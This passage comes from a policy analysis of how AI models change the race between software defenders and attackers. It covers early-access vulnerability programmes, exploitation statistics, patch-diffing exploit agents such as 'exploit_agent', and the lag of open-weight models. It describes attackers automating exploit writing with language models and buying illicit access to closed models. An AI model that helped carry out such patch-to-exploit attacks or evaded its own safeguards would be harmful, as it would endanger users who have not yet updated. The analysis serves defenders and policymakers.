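These figures also leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and disclosed. By Anthropic's count, the partners found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The two figures cover somewhat different organisations, and some flaws may never need a public entry, but the difference is large enough to suggest a long queue of flaws waiting to be fixed and disclosed, each still usable by any attacker who finds it.

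### A smaller share with the same number of attacks

Mosk then examined whether attackers exploited the disclosed flaws. The table shows the share of Glasswing flaws that attackers exploited before the launch, and the estimated change afterwards relative to each comparison group. The starting shares differ because the two comparisons cover different periods.

| When attackers first exploited the flaw | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
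|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | 1.4%, down 0.9 points | 1.6%, down 0.6 points (not significant) |
| Within three months | 1.7%, down 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
| By the day of publication | 1.2%, down 0.8 points | 1.4%, down 0.9 points |

The fall from 1.4% does not mean fewer attacks, because the number of exploited flaws did not fall. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. That number did not change significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

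Before the launch, those 6.5 came from about 340 disclosures a month. The next table shows what the share would be in three hypothetical cases if disclosures then rose by two thirds.

| Case | Flaws disclosed per month | Exploited within three months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 340 | 6.5 | 1.9% |
| Attackers ignore the extra flaws | 567 | 6.5 | 1.1% |
| Attackers use the extra flaws as often as the old ones | 567 | 10.8 | 1.9% |
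| Defenders get to half of the attackers' flaws first | 567 | 3.3 | 0.6% |

Attackers exploit fewer flaws than before only in the last case. The estimated fall of 1.2 points would bring the share down to about 0.7%, close to the share in that case. But the estimate is uncertain enough to fit the second case too, and the unchanged count supports the second case. Mosk concludes that the extra disclosures diluted the share, and regards the evidence for the fall as suggestive, not conclusive.

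The share of zero-days is especially easy to misread. People often discover a zero-day because they detect an attack, whereas a model finds flaws by scanning code. Adding many scanned flaws therefore lowers the share almost automatically, even if attackers behave exactly as before.

The comparison with Chinese firms is also flawed because evidence of attacks on their products takes much longer to appear. For exploited flaws, the median is 175 days after publication for Chinese firms and the day of publication for Glasswing firms. A one-month window therefore misses most exploitation of Chinese products. In the main study period, Mosk could count only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

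The estimate of no change in attacks is also not very precise. It rules out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall, and the comparison behind it includes only two months of disclosures after the launch. Any benefit from finding flaws first would probably take longer to appear, because by the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they would use in the following months.

Encouragingly, attackers do not seem to have used the extra flaws, even though a widely used forecasting system rated them as dangerous as earlier ones and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and choosing the flaws that offer the best return. If so, much of this protection depends on attackers' shortage of skilled labour, which AI could relieve.

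### Outside researchers looked elsewhere

Independent researchers who lacked early access and hoped to be paid for their reports now had to compete with the makers' own AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, relative to researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were no more likely to stop working.

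Some of the benefit may have reached firms outside the programme through people who never used Mythos. But the shift was small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it amounted to about one fewer report on that code every two years. Part of the decline may also come from a drift that began in 2025.

The Glasswing firms also did not lose outside attention overall, because newcomers with no credits in 2024 more than made up for the researchers who left. Many of these newcomers may have been using public AI models, though Mosk did not test this.

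The study has three limitations. Anthropic chose members because their software is important, so the members might have increased their efforts in 2026 anyway. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, which require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict what they share abroad, though Mosk found no sign that these rules or their enforcement changed around the launch. Most important for users, the study has no data on whether anyone installed the fixes, so it provides little evidence about the second race.

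### Attackers who start from the fix

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. It found no case of AI carrying out an attack from start to finish without people, and concluded that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. In May, Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it against many targets at once.

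By November, Google's threat analysts had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web applications before and after each security update to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the analysts as saying that attackers had automated discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time." Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

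The server held data stolen from victims, so the system was more than an experiment, although a comment in its configuration called it a pilot. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some break-ins may have started that way, and the published accounts do not give the number that began with an exploit written by AI. The case is good evidence that attackers can now automate the whole process, but it reveals little about how often they succeed.

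Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports Google's view that attackers may find it more efficient to aim language models at flaws with a published fix than to hunt for zero-days, because they have much less code to examine. Such attackers do not need to be better than Mythos at finding flaws, because they can wait for defenders to find and fix them, then attack anyone who has not updated.

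In late August attackers used two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. According to Riley, security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who probably also used language models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. They gained control of one organisation's network within minutes.

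Attackers can sometimes have a working exploit before users can install the fix. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had appeared in Firefox's public source code but had not yet reached users. Mozilla usually delays publishing bug reports, but this helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Shortening the time between publishing the code and shipping the update would probably help more.

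Broader counts also show attackers becoming more active. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and Markovic reports 22 zero-day exploits in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025.

This seems to conflict with Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change, but the two findings could both be right. Mosk's comparison covers 13 firms and flaws disclosed by the end of May, while Google looked at the wider market in August. PaperCut, for example, was not among the 13 firms. The number of exploited flaws in the largest firms' products may have held steady in spring while attacks on other software increased over the summer. That would fit the prediction by Carlini, Nasr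 and colleagues that AI would make smaller programs worth attacking. August may also have been an unusual month.

Google's *M-Trends 2026* estimated the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at −7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull down a mean like this, so the time for a typical flaw may be quite different.

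Government agencies have reported the same acceleration. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks pairing automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models, had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

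The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using an open-source testing tool against banks, hospitals, energy companies and others since at least August. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports a further warning on 5 December about AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warnings show that the attacks are real and widespread, but they do not measure how much damage the same groups would have done without AI.

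Google's analysts found that automated attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though the analysts expect this to change. Defenders meanwhile have to sort through many AI-written exploits that do not work.

If the British agency is right that these attacks rely on familiar methods, the most useful response for most organisations is to install updates faster and protect passwords and accounts.

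### How long a head start lasts

Early access gives defenders an advantage in the first race until attackers have comparable models. The usual way to estimate how long this advantage lasts is to measure how far open-weight models, which attackers can use freely, trail the best closed ones.

Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind leading closed models in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model from four months earlier, and on a long simulated attack, it was level with one from almost seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in similar tests of open-weight models released between January and September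 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. That is slightly longer than AISI's range suggests, but the two groups used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened again.

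A single number also hides large differences between skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of finding known flaws, but trailed both at developing exploits. Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities, which may explain its high score on that benchmark. The company gave selected security partners access first and delayed the release by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which is enough time to warn people but far too short for most repairs.

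If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would reach abilities like those of Mythos Preview, announced in April, in October or November 2026. AISI cautions that past gaps do not show whether open models can repeat such a large jump. On one government test of exploit development, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, so Chinese developers were still far behind in June.

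But attackers do not have to wait for open-weight models. Exploit_agent was connected to several leading models as well as some running locally, and some of the attackers seen by the British agency bought access from illicit resellers. The open-weight lag is therefore better read as an estimate of when defenders lose the last of their advantage, since an attacker may get useful help from a closed model before then if its safeguards fail.

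Cost also affects how much the lag matters. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker than the other two, but an attacker who needs only occasional successes could make more than 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

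Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that progress in open models had made the dispute about restricted access irrelevant. This seems right about the long run but too dismissive of the short run, because a half-year lead gives defenders enough time to repair thousands of serious flaws. Developers can also renew that lead by giving defenders early access to each new model, so that defenders keep searching for flaws with tools that most attackers lack.

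The value of the head start depends on how many flaws defenders can repair during it. At about 470 extra disclosures a month, the 13 firms in Mosk's study would publish roughly 3,000 extra flaws in six and a half months. Anthropic's partners found more than three times that many serious flaws in their first month. Even allowing for differences between the two figures, defenders seem likely to be limited by how fast they can repair flaws before they are limited by how fast they can find them. Some repairs will also be incomplete. Heldt and colleagues found that other exploits succeeded after the original had stopped working.

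### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A flaw in the queue is dangerous only if an attacker finds it too. Before language models could search code, researchers tried to measure how often this happens.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of a private stockpile within a year, and that an exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 reported flaws, including many in browsers and Android phones. They estimated that two or more parties independently found 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

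The two estimates differ partly because they describe different flaws. RAND studied valuable exploits that people had kept secret, probably including many that were hard to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports about popular programs, where many people were looking in the same places. Their duplicates tended to arrive close together. For Android, the duplicate rate was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90 days, but only a little over 21% within 120 days. If that pattern still holds, delay in repairing a flaw is most dangerous in the first few weeks.

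At the RAND rate, 570 flaws in a queue of 10,000 would be rediscovered within a year. At the higher range, 1,500 to 2,000 would be. Not all of the rediscoverers would be attackers, but these numbers are large compared with the 6.5 exploited flaws a month, or about 78 a year, in Mosk's data.

If attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, leaving those flaws in the repair queue is fairly safe, but repairing them also prevents few attacks. Delay becomes dangerous and early discovery much more valuable when attackers often find the same ones. The number of exploited flaws did not change after Glasswing, which fits a low rate of overlap, though it might also mean that the benefits had not yet arrived.

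AI could raise or lower the rediscovery rate. Two people who give similar models the same program may get similar results, which would raise it. But models can search far more code than people can, and a large program may contain so many flaws that two searches seldom find the same ones. The students at Arizona State University found more flaws in the Linux kernel than Mythos reportedly had, but the totals don't show how many flaws both found. Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for AI searchers comparable to the 2017 estimates.

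### Records that could show who is ahead

Researchers could measure the overlap directly by giving several teams the same program and different models. Suppose one model finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 20 in common. If defenders had used the first model and repaired everything promptly, they would have blocked a quarter of what attackers found with the second. The same figures give a rough estimate of how many flaws the program contains:

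100 × 80 / 20 = 400

This assumes that each search is as likely to find one flaw as another. Both models would probably find the easier flaws more often, so the true total would be higher than the estimate. Pairing the best closed model with the best open-weight one would be especially useful, since defenders and attackers are likely to use those.

When attackers are found using a flaw that was not publicly known, the software's maker can also check its records to see whether its staff or an AI model had already found the flaw and queued it for repair. A high proportion of such cases would show that defenders are finding flaws first but taking too long to repair them. Companies may be reluctant to publish embarrassing individual cases, but they could report totals through an independent body.

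Counts of attacks will become more informative with time. Mosk puts zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products at about four a month. If they occur at random at that rate, six months would bring 24 on average, but the count could normally vary from about 14 to 34, so a drop of a quarter, to 18, would not stand out. Over two years, the same drop would mean 72 instead of 96, which chance would rarely produce. But by then attackers may have similar models, so a continued flow of zero-days would not prove that the early access had failed.

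Measuring the second race requires records of when users install fixes. Makers of browsers and phones often know which versions their customers are running, and could publish the dates by which half, 90% and 99% of them had installed each fix. Researchers could compare those dates with the date of the first confirmed attack on each flaw. Makers of other equipment, such as hospital devices, may not know who has updated, but network surveys could give a rougher estimate. If attacks routinely begin within days and a tenth of users take months to update, faster discovery of flaws will leave those users exposed however good the defenders' models become.
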